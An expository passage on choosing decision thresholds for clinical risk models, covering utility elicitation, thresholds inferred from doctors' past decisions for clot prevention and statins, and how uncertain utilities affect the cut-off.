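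In other methods, people value each outcome separately, which suits patients because they don't need to think about groups of people. In a standard gamble, a person chooses between living with a health problem for certain and a gamble that leads to either full health or immediate death. If they are indifferent when the chance of death is 1%, the problem has a utility of 0.99, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In a time trade-off, they say how much of their remaining life they would give up to be rid of the problem. Giving up five weeks out of ten years also implies a utility of about 0.99. In discrete-choice experiments, people repeatedly choose between two options with different effects, and health economists estimate utilities from their choices.

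Suppose a woman gives the side effects of a preventive drug a utility of 0.99, meaning she would accept a 1% chance of death to avoid them. If she gives cancer a utility of 0.60 and the drug always prevents it, her threshold for taking the drug is a cancer risk of 0.01/0.40, or 2.5%. If she would accept a 2% chance of death instead, her threshold doubles to 5%. If she refuses any chance of death, the side effects get a utility of 1 and her threshold is zero, even if she would strongly dislike them. Her answers about small risks therefore need to be precise, but few people have experience of choosing between a 1% and a 2% chance of death.

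### Inferring thresholds from past decisions

Another option is to infer the threshold from doctors' past decisions. Mittman and colleagues estimated the risk of a clot for 47,889 patients and fitted a curve for the probability of receiving preventive drugs at each level of risk. The curve reached 50% at a risk of 1.25%, which they interpreted as the point where doctors were undecided. They compared this threshold with those from other methods.

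| Method | Threshold | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Health benefits and harms only | 0.3% | 100% |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Health and financial costs | 1.0% | 30% |
| Doctors' past decisions | 1.25% | 26% |
| Padua score, a points system | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' stated views | 5.4% | under 4% |

The first and third thresholds come from the same decision model. Including monetary costs, with a year of healthy life valued at $100,000, more than triples the threshold. Mittman and colleagues regard the cluster between 0.9% and 1.5% as a practical target for guidelines. The Youden index adds little support for this range, because about 1% of the patients had a clot and the index would give a threshold close to 1% for a calibrated model even if the treatment were far more dangerous.

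The doctors' behaviour implies a threshold less than a quarter of the one they stated. The real gap may be larger, because the risk at which half the patients received treatment was probably below 1.25%. Only 26% of patients had a risk above 1.25%, but 61% received preventive drugs. If fewer than half were treated at every risk level below that, the total could reach 61% only if nearly half of the lower-risk patients and nearly all of the higher-risk ones were treated. A treatment rate that rises smoothly with risk would not jump from nearly half to nearly all at 1.25%.

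Habit could produce such a gap. Suppose doctors' true thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 10%, so half of them would treat a patient with a 5% risk. Now suppose 40% of patients get the drug automatically on admission, whatever their risk, and doctors decide about the rest. Half of all patients with a 1.7% risk would then be treated. A researcher would infer a threshold of 1.7%, a third of the doctors' true median, although the doctors' values hadn't changed. Mittman and colleagues note that hospitals have spent decades on quality programmes that favour preventive treatment, so automatic treatment of this kind is plausible.

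Mistaken beliefs about risk could have the same effect. Researchers infer the threshold from the model's risk estimates, but doctors act on their own estimates. If doctors thought every patient's risk was about four times as high as it was, they could apply a 5% threshold and appear to use one of 1.25%. In that case, giving them accurate risks would change their decisions without any change in their values.

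Doctors may also be following an existing rule. An earlier version of the clot study, also called *What Constitutes High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?*, reports that the hospitals required doctors to use a risk calculator when deciding on treatment. Some declined, but the decisions of those who followed it partly reflect its recommendations. Some decisions also reflect harms that the clot model leaves out. Doctors have good reason to withhold heparin from a patient who is likely to bleed, even if the risk of a clot is high, which raises the inferred threshold.

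Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Decision Thresholds for Risk-Stratification Models from Aggregate Clinician Behavior*, inferred a threshold for statins from doctors' prescriptions. They propose using such thresholds as a reference for judging new ones and for monitoring decisions after a hospital introduces a model. Before introducing a new alert, for example, a hospital could check whether it would recommend far more treatment than its doctors now give and, if so, investigate why. But if doctors prescribe statins at 7.5% risk because they are following a guideline, finding a threshold near 7.5% in their records is not independent evidence that the guideline is right.

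### Are utilities too uncertain to use?

Such varied estimates might be a reason not to base any threshold on utilities. Mittman and colleagues favour decision models but acknowledge that these rely on many assumptions and that doctors are less likely to follow a model they don't understand or trust.

Errors in utility matter most when the threshold is low. Dominitz and Manski rescale utility so that it is 1 for an untreated healthy person and 0 for an untreated ill person, and assume that treatment gives everyone the same utility, *U*. Treatment is then best when the risk plus *U* is more than 1, so an error in *U* affects the decision as much as an equal error in the risk. The breast cancer threshold of 1.66% corresponds to a *U* of 0.983. Raising *U* by 0.01 would lower the threshold to 0.7%, and lowering it by 0.01 would raise the threshold to 2.7%. The same changes would move a 40% threshold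 only to 39% or 41%.

Cook recommends decision curves because, in her view, a range of thresholds is often enough. For the same purpose, Flores and colleagues offer a single number, a version of the Brier score that averages a model's losses over a chosen interval of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. The standard Brier score averages them over every threshold from 0% to 100%, including many that no doctor would use.

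A range of plausible thresholds can also help to set the cut-off. Suppose experts agree only that the right threshold is between 5% and 20%. For the normally distributed scores with a prevalence of 10%, the next table shows how much net benefit each rule loses compared with the best cut-off, in true positives per 1,000 people.

| Rule | Loss if the right threshold is 5% | Loss if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|
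| Act at a risk of 10% or more | 4 | 10 |
| Maximise accuracy | 47 | 15 |
| Act on everybody | 18 | 161 |
| Act on nobody | 70 | 36 |

A 10% threshold is better than the other three rules at both ends of the range, so even a rough estimate of the utilities is useful.

For blood clots, the full range of thresholds is too wide to be much help, because all patients qualify for treatment at 0.3% and under 4% qualify at 5.4%. The experts would first need to decide whether to count financial costs and whether the doctors' stated views reflect accurate beliefs about risk. If that narrowed the range to between 1% and 1.5%, the choice of threshold within it would matter much less. Among patients without a high risk of bleeding, lowering the threshold from 1.5% to 1% means treating 290 more people for each clot or major bleed avoided. In a group of 1,000, that is about 110 more courses of injections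 and 0.4 fewer events.

The other reply is that rules without explicit utilities still make the trade-off, since accuracy and the Youden index each imply a ratio between the harm of a false positive and that of a false negative. This is a good answer to the claim that those rules are more objective, but it doesn't prove that an explicit estimate will be better. In the example above, the Youden cut-off happens to fall at a risk of 10%, and a committee with badly mistaken utilities could do worse. Stating the ratio does let other people check it. A doctor can say whether 59 unneeded treatments per cancer is too many, and a patient can object that a stroke is much worse than diabetes.
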